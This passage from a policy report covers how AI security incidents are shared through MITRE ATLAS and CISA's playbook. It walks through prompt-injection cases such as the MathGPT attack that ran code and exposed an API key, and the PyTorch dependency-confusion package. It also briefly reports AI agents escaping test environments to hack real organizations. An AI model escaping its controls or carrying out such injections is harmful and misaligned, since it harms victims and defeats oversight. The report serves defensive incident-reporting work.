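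Confidential reports could also show which of these attacks criminals use. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) introduced three ratings for ATLAS techniques that September. "Feasible" means a technique has worked in research, "demonstrated" means it has worked in a test on a realistic system, and "realized" means an attacker has used it in a real incident. MITRE rated most of the techniques in the OpenClaw report as demonstrated. If a company reported a real attack in confidence, MITRE could raise the technique's rating to realized without naming the company. Outsiders would still have to ask whether the change came from a confidential report or a news story.

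### The growth of ATLAS and the April 2025 date

ATLAS held 15 case studies in October 2021, according to release notes from MITRE (2021). It held 33 in September 2025, and Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* gives a count of 42 for November 2025. The four OpenClaw cases are numbered 48 to 51, which suggests a total of about 50 by February 2026. The collection therefore took nearly four years to double and then grew by about half in five months.

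The September 2025 update included one new case study, which MITRE credited to a user submission. This is the closest thing in these records to a published incident from a contributor. But MITRE also accepts case study proposals openly through ATLAS, and since this one appeared in an update to the public catalog, it more likely came by that route than the confidential one.

Colter and colleagues announced in September 2024 that MITRE's incident site was live, and IT Brew reported on it in October. In May 2025, Sundar listed the launch among the achievements of the 2024 phase. *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*, a 2025 trade article in Cybersecurity Law Report, wrongly dates the launch to April 2025. It adds that MITRE "has already released 32 case studies".

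The mistake probably comes from confusing the incident site with ATLAS, which had an April 2025 release. The number of case studies also fits this explanation, since ATLAS had 32 just before MITRE added its 33rd in September 2025. Those 32 were the whole public collection, and at least 15 of them were almost three years old when the confidential site opened.

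## How CISA's AI playbook handles a report

The AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook explains what companies should send CISA when an attack involves an AI system, how they can limit who sees it, and what the agency may do next. It adds no new reporting channel. CISA already had ways to receive reports of cyberattacks and, since 2021, a partnership with companies called the JCDC, whereas MITRE built a new form and database for AI incidents.

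### The 2024 exercises

CISA worked out much of the playbook in two tabletop exercises, in which participants discuss how their organizations would respond to an imaginary incident as the organizers reveal more of it. The first took place on June 13, 2024, at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia. According to CISA, more than 50 AI experts spent four hours responding to a simulated attack on an AI-enabled system, with participants from the FBI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Department of Defense. CyberScoop's *CISA leads first tabletop exercise for AI cybersecurity* reported that 15 companies took part and that cyber agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand observed.

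Clayton Romans, associate director of the JCDC, told CyberScoop that part of the participants' work was agreeing on a vocabulary, because some of the AI companies were new to the partnership. He also said, in Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024), that the exercise helped CISA learn whom to contact in the private sector about an AI incident, and helped companies learn whom to contact in government. This result is modest but useful, because a warning sent to the wrong person can sit unread while an attack continues.

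In a blog post about the same exercise, Cisco emphasized the AI supply chain. Attackers increasingly target open-source models and software libraries, and many products can depend on the same model or library. The ShadowRay attacks on users of the Ray software a few months earlier were an example.

Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers, hosted the second exercise in San Francisco in September 2024. It simulated an AI security incident in the financial sector (Axios, 2025). This time CISA also invited critical infrastructure operators that were building AI into their own systems, and participants tested a draft of the playbook. About 150 specialists took part in the two exercises, probably more of them in the second.

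Eric Wenger of Cisco told Axios that the exercises let companies look government officials "in the eye" and judge whether they would use shared information as expected. Others involved described the playbook as the product of three and a half years of building trust. Almost all of these accounts come from CISA or participating companies, and they omit results such as how long participants took to recognize the attack or which warnings failed to reach the intended recipients. CISA's page about the exercises includes the scenario for only the first one. The exercises are therefore better evidence that companies were willing to attend than that the procedure works.

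One participant, Lucas, was more critical in *Thoughts*, an undated blog post about one of the exercises. Lucas praised CISA's organization but called "information sharing" too broad a problem. Cloud providers, companies that sell AI services and security vendors hold different data and face different risks. A single large group may include a company's customers, suppliers and competitors. A company may also be more willing to confide in the Department of Defense than in the Department of Justice, or the reverse. Lucas suspected that companies might already have enough channels and stay quiet because the risks of sharing seemed greater than the benefits. In that case, new instructions would help only if they also reduced those risks.

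### The companies behind the playbook

CISA credits 21 companies with contributing to the playbook. They include AI model developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Stability AI), cloud providers (Amazon Web Services and Microsoft), AI security specialists (HiddenLayer and Protect AI), general security and networking firms (Cisco and Palo Alto Networks) and a bank (JPMorganChase).

Only Microsoft, JPMorganChase and HiddenLayer both contributed to CISA's playbook and were among the 16 organizations that MITRE named as Secure AI collaborators in October 2024. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google contributed to the playbook but were not on MITRE's list. MITRE's list had more organizations that use AI in their business.

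The difference matters because companies that use AI often need the model's developer to explain a failure, and CISA has working relationships with several developers. However, the playbook is entirely voluntary, so none of the 21 companies that helped write it took on a duty to share its own incidents.

### What counts as an AI cybersecurity incident

The playbook defines an AI cybersecurity incident in terms of confidentiality, integrity and availability, the three standard properties in computer security. Stealing a model from its developer would breach confidentiality, secretly changing its training data would damage integrity, and flooding it with requests until it went offline would affect availability.

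The bank's leak would fit the definition. So would an attack on a program written by an AI coding tool, because the definition includes systems that AI creates. An event only has to endanger a system to qualify, so the bank could also report a malicious page that its assistant had read and ignored.

The definition fits misuse poorly. If a criminal asks a chatbot to write convincing emails and uses them to break into a hospital's network, the chatbot has worked normally and the network is not an AI system. The hospital could still report the break-in to CISA as a conventional cyber incident, but the chatbot's provider would have little reason to think the playbook applied to its part in the incident.

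According to CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook Fact Sheet* (2025), the playbook also excludes AI safety issues, such as risks to human life, health, property and the environment, as well as fairness and ethics. A bank with a biased credit model could probably report the problem to MITRE, but not to CISA under the playbook.

These limits are reasonable for an agency whose expertise is in defending networks, but some incidents will fall only partly within them. If an intruder altered a hospital's diagnostic model, the playbook would cover the tampering but not the danger to patients. CISA tells organizations to deal with such dangers promptly under their own procedures, so the hospital would have to handle the incident through two separate processes.

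A company may also not know at first whether it has an attack or a malfunction. If an assistant suddenly reveals customer records, the cause could be a malicious instruction or a badly designed connection to the customer database. CISA acknowledges that the root causes of AI security problems are hard to identify, and gives this as a reason to share "early and often". Companies that follow this advice will sometimes report malfunctions by mistake. The checklist partly allows for this by letting senders mark an event as suspicious but unconfirmed.

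### Controlling who sees the information

Anyone who sends information to the JCDC should also tell CISA how to handle it. The playbook's short checklist for this covers the TLP label, who may receive the information, and whether CISA may share it without attribution.

The bank could split its report in two, sending the malicious page's address under TLP:GREEN so that other banks can block it, and keeping the description of the leaked customer data under TLP:RED. TLP labels can't express every sharing restriction, such as "federal agencies, but none of our competitors", so it helps to list permitted recipients separately.

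The list also matters because, by default, CISA may pass information to companies, other federal agencies, state, local, tribal and territorial governments, and foreign partners, within the limits of the label. A bank worried about its regulator seeing the information would want to exclude the regulator explicitly. The 2015 Act separately limits what regulators can do with this information, but only if it meets the Act's definitions.

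Letting the sender choose the audience partly provides the finer rules Lucas wanted. It also gives the bank more control than it has with MITRE, which selects the recipients itself and does not publish their names. However, each sender has to choose during an incident, when its staff are busy and its lawyers are likely to prefer the strictest label, TLP:RED. That label protects the bank very well, but it means the warning helps almost nobody else.

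When CISA shares a report without attribution, readers may still guess which bank it came from, as they may with MITRE. To hide its identity from CISA as well, the bank would have to submit the report through an intermediary such as its industry's ISAC.

### Sharing before anything has gone wrong

The playbook lists seven categories of information that CISA wants partners to share proactively, without waiting for an incident. They cover, among other things, malicious or suspicious activity, trends, threat assessments, public reports about new attackers, and research that a partner is about to publish.

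Unpublished research may be the easiest of these to obtain. A security company that has found a way to hijack a popular AI agent usually plans to announce it anyway to attract customers, so it loses very little by showing CISA the draft a few days early. CISA can then prepare a warning before criminals read the announcement. A victim gains no welcome publicity from describing its own break-in, so CISA will probably hear more from security vendors than from victims. MITRE's best-documented recent cases likewise came from researchers.

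CISA also intends these categories for use outside the JCDC. An ISAC could adopt them for exchanges among its members without involving CISA. Cisco, which helped write the playbook, also lists sector risk management agencies among the playbook's intended users. These are the federal departments responsible for the security of particular industries, such as the Treasury for banking.

### The incident checklist

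The playbook's longest checklist covers incidents and vulnerabilities and has nine parts. CISA reprints it in the fact sheet as a tear sheet that security staff can keep at hand.

| Part | Examples of what CISA wants to know |
|---|---|
| Description | Whether this was an incident, an attempted attack, scanning or suspicious activity; whether the sender observed it directly; how confident the sender is |
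| First detection | How the attacker got in; what revealed the attack; network addresses, file fingerprints and times |
| System and network vulnerabilities | Known flaws that attackers are exploiting; critical flaws with no evidence of exploitation yet |
| Affected AI artifacts and systems | The model's name, version, task, architecture and developer; any agents, outside platforms or software libraries in use |
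| Affected users or victims | Their number, location and industry; the information lost; the type and severity of harm; external systems that the model could reach |
| Broader impacts | Spread to other systems; effects on the business, its suppliers and critical infrastructure |
| Mitigations | What the organization has done so far, such as restoring an earlier version of the model |
| Attribution | The attacker's identity, if known; methods and tools; attempts to remove traces |
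| Technical data | The malicious prompt and the model's response; whether the attack is new; overlap with earlier attacks |

The checklist's nine parts contain nearly 60 items, far more than the few required fields on MITRE's form. CISA welcomes reports that leave some items blank, so a company can send what it has. The playbook also includes a completed checklist for an invented incident, which shows how much detail CISA hopes for.

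Most items on the checklist would apply to any break-in, such as those about changes to the Windows registry, altered file extensions and the servers attackers use to control hijacked machines. Only about a dozen items are specific to AI, so a security team that already knows how to report ordinary attacks has only a little to learn. Lucas doubted that AI incidents differ much from other cyber incidents, and the checklist gives that view some support.

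The AI items cover facts that a conventional report would miss, such as the malicious prompt and the response that proves it worked. Defenders often recognize malware by its hash, a short fingerprint that software calculates from a file. Hashes work badly for prompts because an attacker can change one word and get a completely different hash. Other defenders need to see how the prompt manipulated the model, so CISA asks for material that shows the attack's overall structure.

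Another item is the list of external systems the model may have had direct access to. If the bank's assistant could only look up balances, the hidden text exposed data. If it could also make payments or send email, an investigator has to check those systems for damage too. This item becomes more important as companies give AI agents more tools.

No single organization is likely to know all the answers. The bank has the logs and knows which customers the leak affected, but it may not know the model's architecture or who else uses the same version. The developer knows these details but may lack the bank's logs and customer information. Because the JCDC includes both kinds of company, CISA could combine their accounts, but the fact sheet has no step for this, and the bank's contract with the developer might restrict what either may disclose about the other.

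CISA asks senders to describe the attacker's methods with references to ATT&CK and ATLAS, MITRE's catalogs of attack techniques, where possible. It also mentions STIX, the format on which MITRE based its incident record, as a way to supply signs of an attack. The bank could therefore reuse much of one report for the other scheme, but it would still have to send a report to each.

### Separate routes for incidents and vulnerabilities

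JCDC partners can email a completed checklist to CISA. Organizations outside the partnership can write to the JCDC too. CISA also has a general web form for cyber incidents, which it recommends as an encrypted channel. Partners that use the form should email a JCDC representative as well. Otherwise, the AI specialists could presumably miss an AI incident among the ordinary reports.

Vulnerabilities can take a different route. The checklist has room for flaws that are already public or that attackers are already using. But if someone has a non-public proof of concept, meaning a working demonstration of an attack, CISA wants it through the "Report a Vulnerability" link on its page for coordinated disclosure, so that the product's maker can work on a fix before the public learns of the flaw. Sending the demonstration by ordinary email would create more copies of something that could do harm.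 (Axios described one checklist for attacks and another for vulnerabilities, but the nine-part checklist covers both.)

This division is hard to apply to prompt injection. The text that tricked the bank's assistant is evidence of an incident, and CISA asks for it in the last part of the checklist. The same text also shows how to carry out an attack that may work against every company with a similar assistant, which suggests reporting it as a vulnerability. The fact sheet does not settle which rule takes precedence. A cautious bank could describe the attack in the checklist and send the exact wording through the vulnerability page.

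Neither route replaces a report required by law. A bank that must report a breach to its regulator still has to do so, and emailing CISA meets that requirement only if the relevant rule allows it.

### What CISA does with a report

CISA says it aggregates, validates, analyzes, anonymizes and enriches shared information. In the bank's case, staff might combine the report with one from another bank that mentioned the same web page. They could validate it by checking that the page contained hidden instructions, and analyze how those instructions worked. They would remove the bank's name before passing anything on. Enrichment means adding information from other sources, for example that the same web address had appeared in an earlier fraud.

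In CISA's diagram of the process, a report goes from the first message through triage, which sorts reports by urgency, to analysis and sometimes publication. CISA may also, "as needed", ask for more information, arrange a discussion between its analysts and a partner's, or open a channel in which several organizations work together. Because the exchange can continue after the first report, the bank could correct a mistake or add details as its investigation went on.

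CISA distinguishes routine operations from "enhanced coordination", in which it decides on defensive action as a situation develops. The fact sheet sets no threshold for moving between the two, such as a number of victims or a level of damage. CISA assesses what partners have shared and chooses its actions based on the threat. Partners can suggest priorities and topics for technical discussions, but the fact sheet gives them no right to demand enhanced coordination or to appeal if CISA declines.

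There are eight kinds of action on CISA's list, which it describes as incomplete. For the bank's incident, CISA could:

- send other organizations the malicious address and a way to detect visits to it;
- find and notify other victims, including some that had not noticed the attack;
- work with partners to deal with the server that hosts the page;
- publish an advisory that exposes the attacker's methods.

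CISA could also offer its security services to the organizations at risk. Several of these actions can happen at the same time, with different partners responsible for each.

CISA's clearest advantage over MITRE's channel is that it notifies victims. MITRE sends incidents to a selected community, and an organization outside it may never hear about them. CISA can contact any organization it believes is under attack, even one that hasn't joined a partnership or shared anything, so the usefulness of the bank's report depends less on who belongs to the group.

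### What the sender can expect in return

When a company reports an incident, CISA commits to following the Traffic Light Protocol, and the 2015 Act legally protects information that qualifies as a cyber threat indicator or a defensive measure. CISA has discretion over most other aspects of handling the report. In its launch announcement, CISA said the playbook explains the actions it "may take" after receiving information.

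The fact sheet sets no deadline for triage or analysis. CISA also does not promise to tell the bank what it finds, to warn others, or to send the bank related incidents from other companies. It may well do all of this without being obliged to, because JCDC partners deal with the same officials repeatedly and CISA has an interest in keeping them cooperative.

Some discretion is hard to avoid, because CISA could not promise the same response to a suspicious login as to the theft of a leading AI model, and it may have to withhold details while the FBI pursues a suspect. It could more easily promise to acknowledge each report within a day or two and to tell the sender whether the information was useful. That promise would also give a company's security team something to show its lawyers, who see the risks of sharing more easily than the benefits.

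MITRE is similarly cautious, promising only to consider contributors for membership in the community that receives incidents. Neither organization guarantees that a company that supplies one incident will receive others. Both rely on companies to contribute because those companies expect the system to become useful, which is easier to believe once others have visibly joined.

### Updates and evidence of use

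CISA published the playbook two weeks later than planned and six days before a new administration took office. Jen Easterly, then CISA's director, said the agency would update it regularly, and the fact sheet promises periodic updates, but there is no public sign of a second edition. Axios reported on launch day that CISA's future was uncertain because Republican leaders in the Senate had called for its elimination and Easterly and other senior officials were about to leave. Geller (2026) noted in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that CISA was absent from a White House AI task force by November 2026.

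CISA has helped write new guidance for a type of incident that the playbook barely covers. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) lists ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test advanced AI agents, including notifying the government, coordinating with affected parties and sharing information publicly. Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that the agencies issued it in October 2026, after AI models from several companies had escaped from test environments and hacked real organizations. The guidance concerns agents that take significant actions that neither their operator nor an attacker directed. Much of the playbook's checklist would be blank for such an incident. The attribution part alone has 11 items, and most of them ask for details about an attacker, when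 in this case there is none.

There is also no public account of an incident that a company shared under the playbook. CISA has not credited an advisory to it or published a count of completed checklists. As with MITRE, confidentiality explains why individual cases are not public, but not why there is no count. Even an accurate count would be hard to interpret, because companies were emailing the JCDC about threats before the playbook existed and could keep doing so without the checklist. Alex Levinson, Scale AI's head of security, told Axios that the company would keep sharing with its JCDC partners even if the government dismantled the program. His comment suggests that some participants value the personal relationships more than the playbook.

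### Criticism of the playbook

The most specific published criticism is that the Department of Homeland Security, to which CISA belongs, has often taken weeks or months to pass threat information from companies and local governments to key federal partners. Sam Kinch made this criticism in CyberScoop's *CISA’s AI cybersecurity playbook calls for greater collaboration, but trust is key*, which also praised the checklist and the emphasis on practical cooperation. Kinch listed the FBI and US Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, among the most important of these partners. Kinch works for Tanium, a security vendor, but previously held senior posts at both the department and Cyber Command, and so had probably seen these delays as both sender and recipient.

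Delays of that length would make many AI warnings useless. The malicious OpenClaw add-on that MITRE examined had thousands of downloads within an hour. CISA asks companies to share early, but the playbook's checklists mostly organize what companies send and do little to speed up the government's side, where Kinch saw the problem.

Kinch also recalled that after the 2021 attack on the fuel pipeline operator Colonial Pipeline, many companies were afraid to share incident details with federal agencies because doing so might lead to regulatory trouble or expose their data. This resembles Lucas's point that perceived risks may outweigh benefits. A company that fears the consequences will not write a report, even if a checklist can make it easier. Kinch proposed strict application of the legal protections, clear rules for handling shared information, and secure channels. The playbook addresses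 each of these at least in part, so Kinch's remaining concern was whether CISA and its partners would carry them out.

CISA's playbook mainly tells staff what to share, whereas an incident response playbook usually tells them how to contain an attack and recover from it. In July 2026, *AI Security Priorities* still listed developing response playbooks for AI incidents as a project for the field, and ranked it third in cost-effectiveness. Under the proposal, a company that uses AI might disconnect a compromised assistant from its other systems, while the model's provider might cut off access, stop customers from retraining the model, or return to an earlier version known to be safe. CISA's checklist has a place to record such steps afterward, but the bank's staff would need other guidance to decide which to take first.

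## The three example incidents in CISA's playbook

CISA's playbook uses three incidents as examples. The completed checklist describes how a researcher took control of MathGPT, a public application that used the language model GPT-3 to solve math problems. The example of proactive sharing involves Clearview AI, a facial recognition company that left a code repository open to outsiders. The example of enhanced coordination, in which CISA and its partners decide on defensive action as a situation develops, involves a malicious package that reached users of PyTorch, a free tool for building AI models.

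| Example | Use in the playbook | Date | MITRE's label | Who got in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearview AI | Proactive sharing | April 2020 | Incident | Researchers at SpiderSilk |
| PyTorch | Enhanced coordination | December 2022 | Incident | Unknown |
| MathGPT | Completed checklist | January 2023 | Exercise | Ludwig-Ferdinand Stumpp |

All three incidents are case studies in MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020) and were public well before CISA published the playbook in January 2025. They can therefore show what a useful report contains and who might have used it earlier. Because a researcher or the affected project chose to disclose each incident, the examples don't show whether a company that preferred to keep one private would have reported it. They also don't test CISA's offer to share information without attribution, since the names were already known.

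### The completed MathGPT checklist

MathGPT passed each question to GPT-3, which wrote a short program to work out the answer. The application then ran the program and displayed the result. This design made sense because GPT-3 was bad at exact arithmetic and better at writing code, but it let anyone who could manipulate the model's output run their own code on the application's computer.

On January 28, 2023, Stumpp used prompt injection to make the model write programs unrelated to math, starting with harmless tests. One later program revealed the application's API key, the secret code that let it use GPT-3 at its operator's expense. Another never finished running, and the application stopped responding.

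CISA's sample report gives the same date for the attack and adds that the application restarted two days later. MITRE records only that the server eventually restarted, either manually or automatically. The restart date helps readers judge the damage because it shows that the hang caused an outage of up to two days.

The facts that MITRE has published would fill in much of the checklist:

| Part of the checklist | What is public about MathGPT |
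|---|---|
| Description | Stumpp made a live application run unintended code, and observed it directly |
| First detection | Stumpp told the operators; MITRE mentions no alarm |
| System and network vulnerabilities | The application ran the model's code directly and kept its API key where that code could read it |
| Affected AI artifacts and systems | GPT-3, connected to a Python interpreter, in an application built with the web tool Streamlit |
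| Affected users or victims | The operator, and anyone who tried to use the application while it was down; no numbers |
| Broader impacts | Possible charges to the operator's account; no mention of spread to other systems |
| Mitigations | Filters for certain prompts and a new API key |
| Attribution | Stumpp, by name |
| Technical data | The prompts and a description of what each produced |

MITRE labels the case an exercise, and it was a researcher's demonstration. Stumpp disclosed the attack to the MathGPT and Streamlit teams, who then took the steps in the table. But the attack targeted a live system, MITRE doesn't mention any permission from the operators, and its summary calls the event an "incident". The operators would have had trouble telling it from a criminal attack until Stumpp contacted them, so it is a fair subject for an incident report.

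The sample is labeled TLP:GREEN, a sensible choice for a design flaw that many applications might share. The label restricts nothing here, because MITRE created its public entry for the incident on March 1, 2023. The sample shows how to apply the label, but not how a company chooses between TLP:GREEN and something stricter when the details are still secret.

CISA's sample also rates the harm. For MathGPT, that rating has to combine an actual outage with a potential theft. Stumpp could have used the key to run up charges, but MITRE doesn't report any. The sample's mapping to ATLAS also mixes actual and potential harm. MITRE's version of the attack includes financial harm as a step, although the text says only that the attacker "could have" caused it. An analyst counting techniques across many reports would count financial harm as though it had occurred.

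The mapping is also out of date. CISA's sample has eight steps, while MITRE's current record, last modified in November 2025, has nine. A company that copies ATLAS references into a report should probably note the ATLAS version, or the report will be hard to compare with later ones.

### Gaps in the sample

Some fields in the sample are blank, others are marked "Unknown/Not Willing to Share", and one of the checklist's nine parts is missing, all of which CISA allows.

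The combined answer lets the sender avoid admitting that it is withholding information, but it is less helpful to the analyst who receives it. If a company doesn't know how an intruder got in, CISA could offer to review the logs with its staff. If the company knows but won't say, a stricter sharing label or a call between lawyers might help. CISA could separate the two answers, though some companies that know would still choose "unknown".

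The sample also includes questions, though no feedback is expected. That is a strange model for a voluntary scheme, because a company that asks a question presumably wants an answer, and a good answer is one of the few immediate rewards CISA could give for a report.

The most useful lesson from MathGPT is that when an application directly executes what a model returns, a malicious user can run almost any code. The lesson can be explained in a sentence without naming the application. On February 3, 2023, six days after the attack, Willison (2023) quoted a public remark by Stumpp that gave this explanation and described extracting the API key of a well-known GPT-3 application. Stumpp did not name the application, but it was very probably MathGPT. Other developers could have acted on the warning that day by running model-generated code in an isolated environment that held no keys. The operators'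 own fix was narrower. They replaced the exposed key, which made it useless, and filtered certain prompts, which does little against a request in different words.

Many developers had the same problem. Another ATLAS case describes researchers who found 20 flaws in 11 software frameworks for building applications on language models. The flaws let outsiders run code, and the researchers showed that prompt injection could exploit them in applications already on the internet. The framework makers were best placed to use an early report about MathGPT, since a change to one framework could protect every application built with it. The general warning was already public, so secrecy did not keep it from them. A targeted message from CISA might have reached them when a remark on social media did not, but the sample contains no evidence either way.

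### Clearview AI and proactive sharing

Clearview AI sells police a tool that compares a photograph with images the company has collected from the web, about 3 billion by its own count in 2020. Its source code was in a password-protected repository, but a misconfiguration let anyone register as a new user and log in, as Biometric Update's *Server misconfiguration leaks source code for Clearview AI biometrics apps* explains. Mossab Hussein, chief security officer of the Dubai company SpiderSilk, found the misconfiguration.

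According to Engadget's *Server screw-up exposes Clearview’s facial recognition AI software*, besides code, the repository exposed copies of Clearview's apps, including unreleased versions, and Slack tokens that would have given access to internal messages without a password. One storage bucket held about 70,000 videos from a camera in a Manhattan residential building.

MITRE treats this as an AI security case because someone with access to training data could make the deployed model misidentify people. That risk is more speculative than the leak. Clearview told reporters that it had collected the videos only for debugging, so they may never have been training data. MITRE is more convincing in its broader conclusion that AI systems need ordinary precautions, such as limited access rights and multi-factor authentication, before any special ones.

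Hussein told Clearview about the flaw, so the company could act first. Clearview then offered him a bounty, the usual payment for reporting a security problem. He said he declined it because accepting would have barred him from disclosing the flaw publicly. TechCrunch reported this on April 16, 2020, in an article reposted by the security mailing list BreachExchange, and Techdirt's *Cybersecurity Firm Finds A Bunch Of Clearview's Secret Stuff Sitting Around* (2020) gives a similar account. Clearview acknowledged that SpiderSilk had contacted it but accused the firm of extortion.

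Two other groups could have used an early warning, but they needed different information. Companies with similar repositories needed to know about the registration setting, which they could check in minutes. Unattributed sharing would have served them well, because CISA could have described the setting without naming Clearview. It would have done almost nothing for police departments that used the product. They needed the name because they had to ask whether the exposed keys or messages put their own data at risk, and they had reason to worry, since an earlier breach had already revealed Clearview's customer list.

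The Clearview case is the most informative of the three on confidential exchange because of the dispute over the bounty. Clearview's offer would have kept the flaw private, but that protects other companies only if somebody passes on the lesson. A researcher in Hussein's position could now give CISA a draft before publishing it, as the playbook invites, but this still depends on the researcher choosing to do so. Clearview was already under public criticism for its use of people's photographs, and nothing in the case suggests that it would have told a government agency voluntarily.

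The case also shows a weakness in MITRE's labels. Researchers got into both MathGPT and Clearview, yet MITRE calls the MathGPT case an exercise and the Clearview case an incident. The reason may be that Clearview's lapse exposed real files, but Stumpp also exposed a real key and disabled a live application at MathGPT. The labels alone are therefore not enough to count the real attacks in ATLAS.

### PyTorch and enhanced coordination

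PyTorch began at Meta and now operates under the Linux Foundation. Alongside its stable releases, it offers "nightly" builds, test versions for people who want the newest features. In late 2022, the nightly build for Linux depended on a package called torchtriton, which PyTorch kept in its own package index.

Somebody uploaded another package with the same name to the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public source of Python software. The standard installation tool gave PyPI priority, so it fetched the malicious package, an attack known as dependency confusion. PyTorch (2022) found that the package collected details of the machine, login keys, a system file listing user accounts and up to 1,000 files from the user's home directory, then sent them to an outside domain. Like ShadowRay, the attack went through a shared tool and could reach many organizations at once.

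SC Media's *Popular machine learning framework PyTorch compromised with malicious dependency* reports more than 2,300 downloads of the malicious package. There may have been fewer victims, because the malicious program ran only when a user's code loaded the package, which PyTorch did not do by default. Users of the stable version were safe.

| Date (GMT where a time is given) | Event | Who could act |
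|---|---|---|
| December 25, 2022 | Exposure begins | PyPI's staff, if they noticed the package |
| December 29 | The uploader reports the problem to Facebook, by the uploader's own account | Facebook, which could have alerted PyTorch |
| December 30, about 16:40 | PyTorch learns of the package | PyTorch and PyPI |
| December 30, 22:49 | A code change removes the dependency | PyTorch |
| December 31 | PyTorch publishes a warning | All users |

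The uploader apologized on January 1 and described the episode as security research. The same statement included a claim that the uploader had sent reports to many affected companies and to Facebook, and that Facebook never replied to an offer to hand over the package. If this is true, Facebook had the essential information about a day before PyTorch did. The uploader may have contacted Facebook because it used to run the project, a mistake that the contacts made in CISA's exercises might help prevent.

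PyTorch didn't disclose who alerted it, so one of those companies may have passed the warning on. If none did, this incident is the playbook's best example of what a confidential channel could add. Several companies would each have had a private report about the same package, and any of them could have forwarded the package's name without revealing anything about its own systems. CISA could then have brought PyTorch and PyPI together while other partners searched their networks for traffic to the attacker's domain.

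An even earlier clue was on the package's PyPI page. Security Affairs' *PyTorch compromised to demonstrate dependency confusion attack on Python environments* reports that the page stated that the package was not the real torchtriton and was meant to discover dependency confusion. Anyone who read the page could have raised the alarm, but people who install software automatically rarely look at such pages.

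Experts disagreed about how to classify the event. Some accepted the apology and called PyTorch's warning a false alarm, according to Dark Reading's *Cyberattackers Torch Python Machine Learning Project*. Paul Ducklin of the security company Sophos objected that the program deliberately stole data. PyTorch described the transmissions as encrypted, but Ducklin said they were only scrambled, so anyone who had recorded the traffic could decode it. If he was right, the stolen keys would not be safe even if the uploader deleted the data as promised. Victims needed to replace their keys whatever the motive, and a useful first report could have included that advice while leaving the attribution fields empty.

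PyTorch's public warning was good by the standards of CISA's checklist. It included the dates of exposure, the malicious file's hash, the attacker's domain and a command for users to check their machines. Defenders could put those details straight into ordinary security tools, whereas the MathGPT report would mostly prompt developers to review their designs. In PyTorch Forums' *Compromised PyTorch-nightly dependency chain between December 25th and December 30th, 2022*, one user had found the code change of 22:49 but still asked when the affected builds had disappeared from the download site, and whether loading PyTorch itself or running its diagnostic tool would have triggered the malware.

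## Legal protection under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

A bank that warns CISA about an attack on its AI assistant takes legal risks. A journalist could request the warning under a public records law, a regulator could use it as evidence, and an opponent in court could argue that the bank had given up the confidentiality of its lawyers' advice. The 2015 Act reduces these risks when the bank shares cyber threat indicators or defensive measures. It covers many attacks on AI systems but hardly any malfunctions, and Congress has let it expire twice since September 2025.

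CISA's playbook does not widen this protection. It acknowledges that the Act covers information about AI only where that information meets the Act's definitions.

### What a company gains

The most detailed official explanation of the Act is *Guidance to Assist Non-Federal Entities to Share Cyber Threat Indicators* (2024), from the Departments of Homeland Security and Justice. It lacks the force of law, but it shows how the two departments interpret the Act.

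If someone sues a company for sharing an indicator in the way the Act allows, the court must promptly dismiss the case. The Act also overrides federal and state laws, including privacy laws, that would otherwise forbid the sharing. These protections cover only the sharing, so a customer whose data leaked could still sue the company over the leak. The Act therefore does little about the product liability that makes companies wary of recording their own failures.

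Information shared with the federal government is also exempt from federal and state public records laws. The bank keeps trade secret protection and attorney-client privilege for what it shares, so it could send CISA an analysis its lawyers helped prepare without losing the right to withhold that analysis in court.

Regulators may not use the information the bank shared to regulate its lawful activities or to bring an enforcement action, although they may draw on it when they write cybersecurity rules. They can still investigate if they learn of the leak from a customer complaint or a compulsory breach report.

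Companies that exchange indicators also get an exemption from antitrust law. Two rival AI developers could share information about an attacker but could not use the conversation to discuss prices or customer lists. The exemption mostly adds certainty, because federal antitrust authorities had already said in 2014 that properly designed sharing was unlikely to cause problems.

The Act offers protection from lawsuits and an antitrust exemption only to private organizations and to public bodies that provide utility services. A county-run hospital would generally get neither. The Act also does not entitle anyone to receive information in return for sharing it.

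### Conditions and channels

To qualify, the bank must share for a cybersecurity purpose, meaning to protect an information system or the data on it. It must guard the indicators against unauthorized access and respect any lawful restrictions that came with information it received from others. Before sharing, it must also remove any known personal information that is not directly related to the threat.

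Removing personal information may be the hardest condition to meet in an AI incident, because much of the evidence consists of conversations. DHS and DOJ give the example of a phishing email, in which the sender's address can usually stay but the recipients' names should usually be removed. By the same reasoning, the bank could include the hidden prompt and the attacker's account name, but would have to delete customers' names and balances from the assistant's reply. It would lose the Act's protections for that report if it knowingly left them in, but not if it failed to notice a name.

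The bank would also be safer sharing only the relevant exchanges from its assistant's logs, even though an analyst might find something useful in the rest. According to the guidance, the entire contents of a hacked computer's hard drive, or network logs in bulk, may fall outside the Act.

The choice of recipient affects which protections apply:

| Protection | CISA, by email or web form | FBI, as first recipient | An ISAC or other private organization |
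|---|---|---|---|
| Permission despite conflicting laws | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dismissal of lawsuits over the sharing | Yes | Generally no | Yes |
| Exemption from public records laws | Yes | Yes | Only if the information later reaches a government body |
| No waiver of privilege | Yes | Yes | Only for a later step of sharing with the federal government |
| Limits on regulators' use | Yes | Yes | Only if the information later reaches a government body |

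Incident reports sent by either of the playbook's routes, email or the web form, should therefore qualify, and the bank needs no special wording to invoke the Act. A company that goes to the FBI first does not get the protection from lawsuits, even if the FBI immediately forwards the information to CISA's parent department. If the company tells CISA first, it can then discuss the same indicator with the FBI and keep that protection. It can also write directly to its own federal regulator about a threat. The order may matter little in practice because, according to the guidance, reporting a crime to law enforcement seldom creates liability.

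A company that shares information through an ISAC keeps its legal protection even if the ISAC later mishandles the information, though the ISAC loses its own. The Act does not protect warnings sent directly to a foreign government, even though the JCDC includes foreign partners.

The Act requires the Department of Homeland Security to relay indicators that arrive through its official process to several other parts of government, including the Justice Department and the Treasury. This requirement is hard to reconcile with the playbook, which invites senders to list who may see their information. A bank that wants to keep an indicator from the Treasury should therefore ask CISA, before sending anything, whether it can honor that restriction.

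### Which AI incidents qualify

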